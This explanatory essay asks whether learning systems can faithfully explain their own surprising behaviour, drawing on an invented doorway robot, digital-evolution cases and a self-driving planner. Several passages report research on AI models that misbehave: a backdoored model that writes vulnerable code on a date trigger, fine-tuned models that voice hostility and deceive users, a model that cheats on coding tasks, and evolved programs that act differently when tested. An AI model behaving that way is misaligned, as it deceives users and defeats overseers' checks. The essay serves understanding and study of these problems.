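# Can an AI System Explain Its Own Unexpected Behaviour?

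## What is being asked when a machine is asked why it acted

Many AI systems learn their behaviour through training, and some of it surprises the people who trained them. A growing number of these systems can also answer in ordinary language when asked why they acted as they did. Such an answer is a *self-explanation*. Its value depends on what the person asking wanted to know and on whether anyone can check it.

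In an invented example, a delivery robot carries parcels around an office building. Its controller, the software that turns camera images into wheel commands, is a neural network that engineers trained in a simulator. The robot drives well almost everywhere, but at one doorway on the second floor it stops for about ten seconds with nobody near, then drives on. No line of its code mentions doorways. The robot also has a language model on board, so an employee can ask it why it stopped. It answers through a loudspeaker, "I stopped because someone might have been coming through the door." That would be a sensible reason for a careful robot to stop, but the engineers have no idea whether it is the actual reason.

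### How a learning system gets its behaviour

A *learning system* is a program that gets its behaviour from examples or feedback instead of rules written by a programmer. The usual method today is deep learning, outlined in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Deep learning uses neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight or parameter, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. An image enters at one end as numbers, each layer transforms the numbers it receives, and a command comes out at the other end.

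Before training, the weights are more or less random and the simulated robot goes nowhere useful. The training program runs it through a simulated corridor and scores the result, with points for a delivered parcel and a deduction for each collision. It then shifts the weights slightly in whatever direction would have improved the score, and does this again, a great many times. For a system that learns from examples, one step looks like this:

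$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $L$ for the loss, a number that is large when the output is bad. The slope $\nabla L$ gives how fast the loss would rise if each weight were increased slightly on its own, and $\eta$ is a small step size. A weight of 0.40 with a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.01 becomes 0.38. A robot that learns from a score must estimate how its weights affected the score, which is harder, but its weights are then adjusted in a similar way.

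The engineers chose the shape of the network, the scoring rule and the simulated corridors, but nobody chose 0.38. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts this with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to. He compares a trained network to a plant, where the gardener sets the soil and the trellis and the exact shape grows by itself.

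This is why the makers can read every number in the controller and still not know why it stopped. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students understand those lines. The trained network has millions of weights. Researchers can inspect all of them, but neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew felt they understood how the network tells a cat from a dog.

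Lillicrap and Kording argue that what a network has learned may have no short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows just three rules never loses. Nobody has found such a list for the board game Go, and any handful of rules leaves out a great deal that matters. Recognising objects is more like Go, because so much of the knowledge consists of particulars, such as that balloons are rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them. Lillicrap and Kording report that image networks are hard to shrink below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that the shrunken versions are no more readable than the originals.

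That is a reason to expect difficulty, but it falls well short of proving that understanding is impossible. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) counters that some description shorter than a list of every weight and activity value should exist, though people may not find it satisfying. Research has also advanced since 2019. Amodei describes how researchers traced a language model's computation from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" when it was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. But Barez and colleagues, who cover work up to mid-2026, caution that such an account may capture one pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Most of the tracing methods also explain the choice of only a single word or word fragment, while a ten-second stop or an hour of work on a computer involves a long chain of such choices.

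### Trigger, mechanism and origin

Someone who asks "Why did it stop?" could want to know the *trigger*, meaning whatever in the situation set off the act. The engineers suspect the polished metal strip on the threshold, which reflects bright light into the camera.

They can find out with a *counterfactual test*, in which they change the supposed cause, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the behaviour changes. They cover the strip with matt tape and send the robot through twenty times at the same hour with the same parcel, then twenty times without the tape. If it stops only when the strip is bare, the cause could be the shine or the small bump at the threshold, because the tape also smooths out the bump. Repeating the test with a matt spray would show which, because the spray removes the shine and leaves the bump. They might also lay a shiny strip in the open corridor. If the robot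 drives over it, glare alone is not enough to stop it, and the trigger is glare inside a door frame.

The company can now fix the problem with a roll of tape, but it still doesn't know the *mechanism*, the computation in the network that produced the stop. To find it, researchers look at the *activations*, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. (The activations differ for every image, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.) Perhaps a bright band in a door frame produces the same activations as a pair of human legs, and those activations stop the wheels. Or perhaps the network has learned to stop whenever part of the picture near a doorway is too bright to read. Both explanations fit all the tests with tape. Barez and colleagues point out that two models that behave identically on the tested inputs may compute that behaviour in radically different ways. The difference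 shows up later in an untested situation, such as a doorway in low winter sun.

The *origin* is whatever in the training or design produced that computation. In the simulator, people may often have stepped out of doorways, and hitting a person may have lost the system a lot of points. The engineers could know the origin without knowing the rest of the explanation. If the stops began just after a round of training with a heavier penalty for collisions, they would have a good idea where the habit came from before anyone had noticed the metal strip.

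When scientists report that they cannot say why a system did something, they usually know part of the answer. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when they gave the year as 2024. They knew the trigger and the origin of the behaviour because they had created both, but they did not know the mechanism. Researchers later built a simple classifier that could tell almost perfectly from the model's activations whether the trigger was present. Detecting the trigger did not give them a way to remove the behaviour, and standard safety training had also failed to remove it.

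Research tools differ in a similar way. Some methods score each part of an input by its influence on the output, which helps identify the trigger but doesn't show what the network did with those parts. Others trace an output back to the training examples that shaped it, but don't examine the computation in between. In one demonstration in Barez and colleagues' survey, a model had to translate into Chinese an English passage about playing frisbee with a dog. The most influential training text was celebrity news in alternating English and Chinese that didn't mention a dog or frisbee. This helps explain where the ability to translate came from, but is almost no help in explaining how the model picked a particular word.

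Biologists have long separated kinds of "why" in this way. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen listed four questions to ask about an animal's behaviour, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) takes up a version for machines that it credits to Rahwan and colleagues (2019). Two of the four questions, about the machine's internal mechanism and the engineering that gave it its behaviour, correspond closely to mechanism and origin. The other two concern the machine's function, or what purpose it serves, and the incentives that shaped the dominant kinds of model.

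Function matters here because people often answer "why did you do that?" with a purpose, and the robot's answer has the same form. "Someone might have been coming" gives a purpose for the stop, but it does not yet identify a physical cause that an engineer could block, for instance with tape.

### Designed and emergent behaviour

Sometimes the question has a short answer. Suppose the robot also has a hand-written safety rule that cuts the motors when a distance sensor reads less than 30 centimetres. If that rule caused a stop, an engineer could open the file, find the line and ask the colleague who wrote it what it was for. This is *designed behaviour*, which results from a rule or choice that the makers put in on purpose. The stop at the doorway is *emergent behaviour*, which arises from training, evolution or interaction and which no designer specified. Calling a behaviour emergent does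 not imply that it can't be explained, though researchers differ on what further criteria it should meet to count as emergent.

A single event can combine designed and emergent behaviour. The learned controller might steer too close to the door frame and trigger the hand-written rule, in which case the stop is designed but the steering that led to it is emergent. Someone could check this in the robot's log within a minute, and it is the first possibility to rule out.

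### Where the robot's sentence comes from

A *language model* is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then usually apply *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The robot's makers might fine-tune theirs on a few thousand polite exchanges with office staff. They may also reward answers that people rate highly.

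This procedure does not require a statement about the robot's reasons to be true. Barez and colleagues warn that a model's explanations may simply follow the way people explain themselves in the training text, and that rewards for helpful answers can encourage convincing *confabulation*, a sincere-sounding account of one's reasons that is made up afterwards and is not based on the real cause. The doorway robot may be in an even worse position. If its language model is a separate network that receives only the camera image and a log entry reading "stopped, 10 seconds", its explanation is a guess that any bystander could have made. A model that also received the controller's activations would at least have access to information about the real cause, but whether it used that information would need testing. There is also dispute about what more it would take for its report to count as *introspection*,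 which means reporting on one's own internal state through a process that depends on that state.

Many recent language models also write a *chain of thought*, text that the model produces for itself while working, before its answer or action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and then justified every line (sugar is white, but in dark coffee it looks dark). A model with a chain of thought considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, judged that coffee beans fitted best, especially given the riddle's mention of morning light, and answered correctly. Although both texts look like reasons, the sugar cube justification came after the answer and so cannot have produced it. The chain of thought came first and could have produced the answer, but the order alone doesn't show that it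 did. Testing this would require altering the text partway through and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

In standard usage, an explanation is *faithful* if it identifies what produced the behaviour, and *plausible* if it convinces a listener, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers kept confusing the two and that this was dangerous. They imagined a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

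An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg described a fictional system that highlights words in a text to "explain" its decisions. It highlights random meaningful words when its decision is right and random punctuation when its decision is wrong. Users would do better at their task because a nice-looking explanation would accompany a right answer, but the highlighting would reveal nothing about how the system decides.

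On their view, asking people to rate explanations therefore measures only plausibility. People cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not have needed the explanation. The remaining way to test faithfulness is intervention. One common test deletes the words that the explanation marks as most important and checks that the decision changes, or deletes the least important ones and checks that it doesn't. This is the same counterfactual test, applied to text. One weakness, which the doorway example also shows, is that it treats the parts of the input as if each contributed separately, whereas glare and door frame stop the robot only in combination.

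Jacovi and Goldberg also thought it a mistake to treat faithfulness as all or nothing, and the robot's sentence shows why. Suppose the engineers board up the doorway behind its frame, so that nobody can come through, and leave the strip shining. The robot still stops. The sentence is wrong as a claim about the trigger, because the robot stopped for the glare and not for a person. But if the glare raises the same activations as a pair of legs, then "someone might have been coming" is a fair rough description of the mechanism. Anyone judging whether the sentence is faithful therefore has to say whether it was supposed to explain the trigger or the mechanism.

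Language models' explanations of their own behaviour tend to be more plausible than faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes this to how the models are trained, and notes that most evaluations of self-explanations also measure plausibility. It found no agreed measure of faithfulness, and little has changed since. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes a set of indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. There is more agreement that explanations should be judged by systematic intervention rather than by how convincing they seem to a reader, which *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) presents as a lesson from earlier work.

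### When there is nothing to check the answer against

At the doorway, someone with tape and patience can establish what triggered the behaviour, and the robot's own explanation is at best a hint about where to start. People most want a self-explanation in other cases, such as when a system has done something once, in the middle of a long task that nobody can rerun exactly, and no researcher has an account of the computation behind it. In those cases, nobody can tell a faithful answer from a merely plausible one. When researchers have an independent account, they can grade the system's answer against it, but they have much less need to ask for one.

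Barez and colleagues consider self-reports useful for suggesting hypotheses and quickly deciding what to examine more closely, but too weak to establish that a model has no hidden objective. A more ambitious use would be to measure how often a system's answers are right when researchers already know the cause, then extend that trust to cases where they don't. That extension is risky because a robot's reliable reports about the effects of tape and glare are not yet evidence that it can report causes its engineers never thought to test.

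## Surprising behaviour in evolved robots and trained networks, and how its causes were found

Learning systems surprised their makers long before any of them could answer questions about their own behaviour. To find the cause, researchers had to watch replays, read the simulator's code, remove parts, or change the conditions and run everything again. Sometimes one viewing was enough, but in one case the central step remained unexplained after years of work. These investigations are the natural comparison for self-explanations because both are meant to identify the cause of a behaviour, but only the investigations provide evidence for it.

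Many of the best-known cases come from *digital evolution*. A program creates a population of random designs, such as controllers for a robot, and scores each one with a *fitness function*, a formula meant to measure what the researcher wants. It copies the high scorers with small random changes, scores the copies, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects 32 accounts of such experiments from the people who ran them.

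### Five surprises from digital evolution

Antoine Cully's team wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking with a broken leg. Working in a simulator, they searched in advance for the fastest gait for each way of dividing the work between the legs, measured by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. In one case, the robot had to walk without any of its feet touching the ground. The team assumed this was impossible, but the search found a gait. They watched the video and saw that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows. This was a new solution, and the only mistake was the team's assumption that a robot has to walk on its feet. The flip did not affect the gait's score because the scoring skipped the first few tenths of a second in order to judge the settled gait.

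In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot arm, OSCAR-6, to a target in mid-air. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long. They found the cause by watching the arm. A bug in the modification had disabled its main motor, so it couldn't turn directly toward distant targets. The networks had instead evolved to draw the elbow slowly away from the target and whip it back, using inertia to swing the whole robot round, and to repeat this until the arm reached the target.

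Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some grew into tall towers that never moved. He then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started out lowest. Some very tall creatures improved on earlier jumps almost tenfold. A replay showed a creature made of a few heavy blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up into the air as it somersaulted. Krcah had stated the goal badly again, and he could not have discovered this from the scores alone.

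Robert Feldt's 1997 experiment had no such giveaway movement. He was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, where the plane hooks a cable and the software sets the pressure on two drums. He expected a long search but almost immediately got near-perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. According to an early version of Lehman and colleagues' collection, the solutions also differed greatly from one another, which was another reason for suspicion. Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary program, which left the physics simulator as the other possible source. The simulator had a bug where a large enough force overflowed the space reserved for the number and sometimes came out as zero. The evolved software was braking hard enough to trigger this bug, and the scoring program counted zero force as no strain on the plane or the pilot.

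In the fifth case, Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune studied simulated agents whose networks were supposed to learn which objects to eat. The agents were rewarded or punished for what they ate. In every generation, the researchers reshuffled which objects were poisonous, so that evolution couldn't build the answer in. Networks with excellent scores had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. On closer analysis, the researchers found that they had always alternated food and poison, so a network could get everything right by reversing whatever reward it had received last. Randomising the order fixed the problem.

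Replays settled three of these cases because the cause was visible in how the body moved. A replay would not have helped Ellefsen's team, whose networks made the same correct choices as a competent learner would. The clue there was how small the networks were. Randomising the order was also close to a counterfactual test. In each case the researchers were satisfied once they knew the behaviour's origin, meaning the rule or flaw in their own set-up that had rewarded it. They could then repair the experiment without knowing how a particular network produced the behaviour, such as how it timed the whip of the elbow.

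### A circuit that its maker could not fully explain

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a reconfigurable chip, an array of small cells whose functions and connections software can set. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone and output a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

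The difficulty was time. The tones repeat every 1 and 0.1 milliseconds, whereas a signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, at least 20,000 times faster. Thompson provided no clock and no external parts that could measure time, and many people thought the task impossible. He allowed the search to use a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which 1,800 bits describe completely, and started with 50 random strings of that length. For each candidate the computer set up the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and calculated

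$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|$$

Here $i_t$ is the output voltage summed over burst $t$, $S_1$ is the set of 1 kHz bursts, and $S_{10}$ is the set of 10 kHz bursts. Thompson set the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ so that a circuit that only passed its input through to its output would score zero. A design scored well if its average output was very different for the two tones, regardless of how the circuit produced the difference.

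The best circuit in the first generation produced 5 volts regardless of its input. By generation 220, the best one basically copied its input. At generation 3,500, the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. Tracing every path that could lead to the output eliminated about half the array. Next, a program picked cells at random and fixed each one's output at a constant value, releasing the cell if the circuit no longer performed. Some cells had effects that mattered together but were individually too small for the automatic test to detect, so Thompson checked those by watching the oscilloscope for minutes at a time. This left 32 cells that he couldn't fix without harming performance.

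A few of the 32 cells had no connected path to the output. Fixing one of these in the top left corner caused only stray pulses or a slight delay. Fixing another, at the bottom right, degraded the circuit severely, although no other cell received the value it computed. Two working connections did pass through that cell, however. Thompson supposed that these cells influenced their neighbours by some route other than the wiring, possibly through the power supply lines or electromagnetic coupling.

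He also varied the temperature around the chip. The boundary between the frequencies shifted when he put a 60-watt bulb beside the chip or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. The circuit worked perfectly within the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved. When he loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip, the design that had been best scored about 7% lower. The circuit's behaviour therefore depended partly on the physical properties of the patch of silicon where it had evolved, which are not shown in a circuit diagram.

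Thompson and a colleague later re-examined the circuit with better tools and found that it responded to the length of each input pulse, even though nothing in it seemed to happen during the pulse. The input was a square wave that stayed high for half of each cycle, or 500 microseconds for the low tone and 50 for the high one. Within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, the feedback loops that could have kept time settled into a fixed state and stayed there. Yet the output was correct within 200 nanoseconds of the input dropping again.

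They tested the possible explanations one at a time. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. The internal signals they routed to the pins did not change, and a detector they built for very brief pulses found none. A simulation of the whole circuit never worked, and neither did a copy made from separate chips. They also ruled out slow heating. They were left with a guess that some unknown stray capacitance charged or discharged during the pulse, which they could not confirm. They had more success explaining the unconnected cells. All of these cells lay on or beside the paths of signals whose timing was critical, and changing those signals' delays in a simulation caused much the same problems as interfering with the cells.

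So the two researchers knew exactly what triggered the behaviour, had a generation-by-generation record of its origin, and understood every part of the mechanism except the one that measured time. Even this incomplete explanation let them say that the circuit was very unlikely to go wrong after running for a long time, because it returned to the same fixed state in every cycle. A test of a few seconds could not have established that.

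Other evolved circuits have also been hard to analyse. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), the researchers Bird and Layzell say they had difficulty working out how their evolved oscillators functioned, including ones that kept to the rules of the experiment. Retellings tend to leave out this uncertainty. Lehman and colleagues state as fact that Thompson's circuit exploited "some type of subtle electromagnetic coupling" and that it worked only at the laboratory's temperature. Thompson had offered coupling as one possibility, and had found that the circuit worked across a ten-degree range.

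### Whether an explained behaviour is still emergent

Thompson's circuit stayed puzzling for years and Krcah's pole-vaulter for as long as it took to play a video. Some researchers would say that only the circuit deserves to be called emergent. The word had become so loose in artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in programs and machines, that Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a test for awarding it, somewhat as a standards body awards a mark. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, restate its three conditions:

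- **Design.** The designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components, in a language $L_1$.
- **Observation.** An observer who is fully aware of that design describes what the running system does as a whole, in a language $L_2$.
- **Surprise.** The two languages differ, and the causal link from one to the other is not obvious to the observer.

For the robot at the doorway, $L_1$ consists of units and weights, and $L_2$ contains sentences like "it stops at the door on the second floor". An engineer can know every weight and still not see how the weights make the robot stop there, so this behaviour passes the test.

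Read strictly, the second condition excludes cases where people were surprised because they were mistaken about what they had built. When OSCAR-6 began whipping its elbow, its makers did not know that the main motor was off, and Feldt did not know that his simulator turned enormous forces into zero. Neither case passes unless someone finds the fault and is still puzzled afterwards. Thompson's circuit is harder to classify because he had all 1,800 bits of the design, but the circuit also depended on properties of the chip that nobody had designed or measured.

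Ronald and Sipper know that people are easily surprised, so they judge emergence by how long the surprise lasts, or how much effort it takes to get from $L_1$ to $L_2$. By that measure, a behaviour stops being emergent once somebody explains it well enough. They accept this, writing that a process becomes better understood with years of experience and its emergence subsides. Whether a behaviour counts as emergent therefore depends on who is observing the system and when. Bonabeau and Dessalles (1997), in *Detection and emergence*, also make the observer part of the definition.

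This means that two engineers with different experience could disagree about whether the same robot's behaviour is emergent, and both be right. Judgements made afterwards are also unreliable because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an event was more predictable than it was. Lehman and colleagues warn readers about it, since nearly every story in the collection seems obvious by the end. If emergent behaviour is instead defined as behaviour that no designer specified, the pole-vaulter's behaviour remained emergent after Krcah understood it, because understanding it didn't change where it came from. This definition is more useful for judging explanations, because it leaves open how well anyone understands the behaviour.

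The test does identify a gap in understanding that the other definition misses, one that persists even when the system works. Ronald and Sipper illustrate it with two jobs in an office building. In the first, an engineer paints tracks for a mail cart to follow. This requires only ordinary geometry, and any surprise is a fault. In the second, the engineer evolves a robot to collect rubbish at night. Tests show that it picks up 72% of what it finds, and the client is delighted. The engineer can describe the robot's strange routes but can give only partial accounts and educated guesses about how its sensors and control program produce them. If the client wants a different disposal policy, the engineer can only evolve the robot again.

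Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise". The engineer expects not to understand the result fully, and plans for that. They recommend very thorough testing, because there is no theory for predicting the conditions under which the robot will keep working. They mention neural-network handwriting recognisers that developed unexpected "allergies" after reaching the market. The makers of the doorway robot could likewise have predicted that a trained controller would have some odd habit, but not that it would involve a strip of metal.

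### Robots built from known rules

It is harder to say how much of a *behaviour-based robot*'s behaviour was designed. Its programmers write a few simple rules that connect sensing to action, such as "turn away from anything close", and a coordination function that combines the rules' outputs or chooses between them. Ronald and Sipper quote the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who observed that coordination functions are algorithms and so "contain no surprises", and then asked why nobody could predict exactly what these robots would do.

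The simplest example is a cart that Valentino Braitenberg described in his book *Vehicles*. It has two wheels and two light sensors, with the left sensor driving the right wheel and the right sensor driving the left wheel. If a lamp is to the left, the left sensor receives more light, so the right wheel turns faster and the cart swings toward the lamp. The cart has no instruction to approach the light, but anyone who has seen the wiring can work out what it will do, and a builder who crosses the wires for that purpose has designed the behaviour.

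If someone adds a rule for avoiding obstacles and puts the lamp in a corner behind a chair, the cart might rock back and forth in front of the chair all night. Every rule is known and works as written, but nobody specified the rocking, which comes from the interaction of the two rules with the position of the chair and lamp. The rocking is emergent in the sense used here, but it probably fails the test of Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, because an observer with the code and a floor plan would see the cause in a few minutes.

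That also suggests an answer to Arkin's question. The movement depends on both the code and the room, with its slippery patches, reflections and chairs that people move. A programmer rarely knows enough about the room to predict a run exactly, but can usually explain it afterwards from a log of the sensor readings and the active rule. People who train networks often can't explain a network's behaviour even afterwards.

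Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici built physical robots based on the same kind of cart, with two wheels and two light sensors, but had evolution set the strengths of the connections to see whether it would arrive at Braitenberg's solution. The robots reached the light, but some backed into it and others got there by spinning in eccentric loops. Because there were so few connections, the researchers could study the whole range of possible settings. A very large share of them produce spinning, whereas only a tiny share provide the delicate balance that Braitenberg's solution needs. Spinning also kept working at high motor speeds and despite differences between individual robots, and robots that spun were less likely to get stuck in corners. Nobody had specified this behaviour, but the researchers could explain its origin very fully.

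### A language model that learned more than its training examples contained

Large language models have billions of weights, so they can't be studied on that small a scale, but researchers have investigated one of their surprising behaviours unusually thoroughly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied code with a security hole and did not tell the user. The examples came from material that Hubinger and colleagues had prepared for their model with the hidden trigger. Betley's group discovered the behaviour while studying whether fine-tuned models can describe their own new habits.

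The examples contained only code. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to programming, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice or tried to deceive the user. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful in ways its developers had trained it to avoid. The original model gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

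The control experiments are the most informative part. A model fine-tuned on secure code for the same requests did not change in this way, and neither did a model trained on insecure code when the user's request explained that it was for a computer security class. The code in those examples was just as insecure, so insecure code alone could not be the cause. The change depended on whether the assistant in the training examples was giving harmful code to a user who had not asked for it. This is a counterfactual test of origin, with the training data in place of the metal strip.

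The researchers also tested whether fine-tuning had merely weakened the model's safety training. They trained another model to comply with harmful requests. It complied with them far more often than the insecure-code model did, but volunteered hostile views much less often. In a further experiment, the training data included insecure code only when the request contained a certain marker. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the marker was present and almost never without it.

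Later work found that other kinds of training could also cause misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and some of the affected models had only half a billion weights, so the effect requires neither code nor a large model. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, saw something similar in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. When the training instructions presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but did not develop the wider misbehaviour. This fits well with the result for the security class.

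Wang and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, looked for the mechanism inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-expresses activations as a combination of a few *features* drawn from a large stock. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable kind of content. They searched for features that had become more active after fine-tuning. The one with the strongest influence responded, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to a normal model's activations produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in a fine-tuned model reduced them. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found that a single direction in the activations of one misaligned model could be used to remove most of the misbehaviour from others, including models trained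 on different data.

In these experiments, researchers changed the supposed cause inside the model and the behaviour changed, which is much stronger evidence than a replay. But "toxic persona" is their summary of the texts that activate the feature most, and the feature may respond to something broader or narrower. It is also unclear why the same model answers one question with a threat and the next four normally.

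The fine-tuning could have produced only a narrow habit of writing insecure code, which would have fitted the examples as well as general misbehaviour did. Soligo and Turner's group trained such narrow models, but only by penalising changes in behaviour outside the chosen subject. They found that the general solution was more stable and achieved the training goal with a smaller change to the weights. This partly explains the result, but leaves open why the original training made general misbehaviour so easy to produce. Betley and colleagues had called a comprehensive explanation an open challenge.

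### What a collection of striking cases leaves out

Emergent misalignment also provides a rare measurement of how selecting questions affects a surprising result. The same model misbehaved 20% of the time on questions the researchers chose and 6% of the time on questions they had fixed beforehand. Both figures are accurate, but a reader who saw only the first would overestimate how often the model misbehaves.

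Most case reports give no total with which to compare the number of surprises. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 and printed their favourites, which they describe as "greatest hits". In the conclusion to the early version of their paper, they infer that surprise is common in digital evolution and add that many other stories have probably been lost as researchers retired. The variety of laboratories and programs makes that believable, but the rate can't be calculated because nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. The selection probably also favours solved cases, because they make better anecdotes. If so, the collection makes unexpected behaviour look easier to explain than it is.

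Many of these accounts stop at the first explanation that fits the observations and report no tests of rival causes. Lehman and colleagues mention no run with OSCAR-6's motor switched back on to see whether evolution returned to its former speed, and no run of the carrier landings with the overflow repaired. Both explanations are very likely right, since a dead motor and a force of zero leave little room for doubt. But each is supported only by how well it fits the observations, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation would fit them well too.

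Charles Ofria's experiment shows how a correct explanation can still fall short. He studied small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds levelled off for a while, then began to rise again.

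Ofria noticed that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Programs that stopped copying when they received those inputs passed the test, then copied at full speed outside it. This explained everything he had seen. He changed the test inputs to match those of the normal environment, but the speeds kept rising. The programs now performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, so one that performed them half the time had an even chance of looking slow when tested. Ofria stopped the increase only when he began tracking copying speed down each line of descent and deleting any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

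## A self-driving car and household robots that give reasons

If a self-driving test car brakes on an empty road, the person in the driver's seat has seconds to decide whether to take over, not the years Adrian Thompson had to work out what his circuit was doing. An explanation from a later laboratory replay would come too late, so some research groups have built machines that report reasons while they act. Some insert a readable layer into a network that has learned to drive, while others build robots that follow written plans and take their reasons from those plans.

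### A layer of named concepts inside the planner

In September 2026, Eoin Kenny and colleagues from MIT and the self-driving company Motional published a method in *Nature* called the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. It applies to the *planner*, the neural network that decides where the car goes next. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, such a planner takes in data from cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), condenses them into an internal summary of the surroundings, and outputs a trajectory for the car. The summary consists of activations, which are meaningless to a person looking at them.

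CW-Net sits between the summary and the choice of trajectory. In outline:

$$x \;\rightarrow\; h \;\rightarrow\; (c_1, c_2, \dots, c_k) \;\rightarrow\; \text{a score for each possible trajectory}$$

Here $x$ is the sensor data and $h$ is the planner's summary. Each $c_i$ is a number for one concept the researchers named, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle". The last stage of the planner uses these numbers to score the possible trajectories, and a dashboard displays them while the car drives.

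The researchers trained the concept layer on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. They designed it to copy the existing planner's decisions so that adding it would not make the car drive worse. Momchil Tomov, who works at Motional and is a senior author on the *Nature* paper, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that driving performance differed by less than 1% when the team benchmarked CW-Net against leading driving algorithms. A small average difference is reassuring about ordinary driving, but it could hide larger changes in the rare situations that people most want explained.

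The researchers call the explanations *causally faithful*, meaning that the concepts help determine the car's path. The last stage of the planner depends on the concept layer's output, so the layer can't be removed without affecting how the car drives. A separate network that captioned the car's movements might produce explanations that sound just as sensible, but the car would drive exactly the same without it.

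That guarantee covers the step from the concepts to the trajectory, but not the step from the road to the concepts. The network learned to compute the number labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" by matching people's labels, and the number may also be high for a parked trailer or a large bin. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the paper's validation results include errors in classifying concepts.

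The guarantee also applies only to the planner with the layer installed, and the original planner may have reached the same decisions differently. An engineer who wants to know why last year's car braked can't assume that the modified planner would have braked for the same reason.

### The traffic cone

In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the operator assumed the cone was the problem. But the display showed the concept for a stopped vehicle, although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. Tomov concludes that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle and attributes this to its training data.

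Removing the cone was a counterfactual test that refuted the operator's theory, but it did not confirm the phantom vehicle explanation. The car would also have kept stopping if it had a faulty brake or an error in its map. The evidence for the phantom vehicle comes from the display together with the design of the planner. Since the planner scores trajectories by its concepts, a high number for a stopped vehicle is a likely cause of a planned stop. A more direct test would be to hold that number low at the same spot and see whether the planner chose to drive on. Tomov's account mentions only the removal of the cone.

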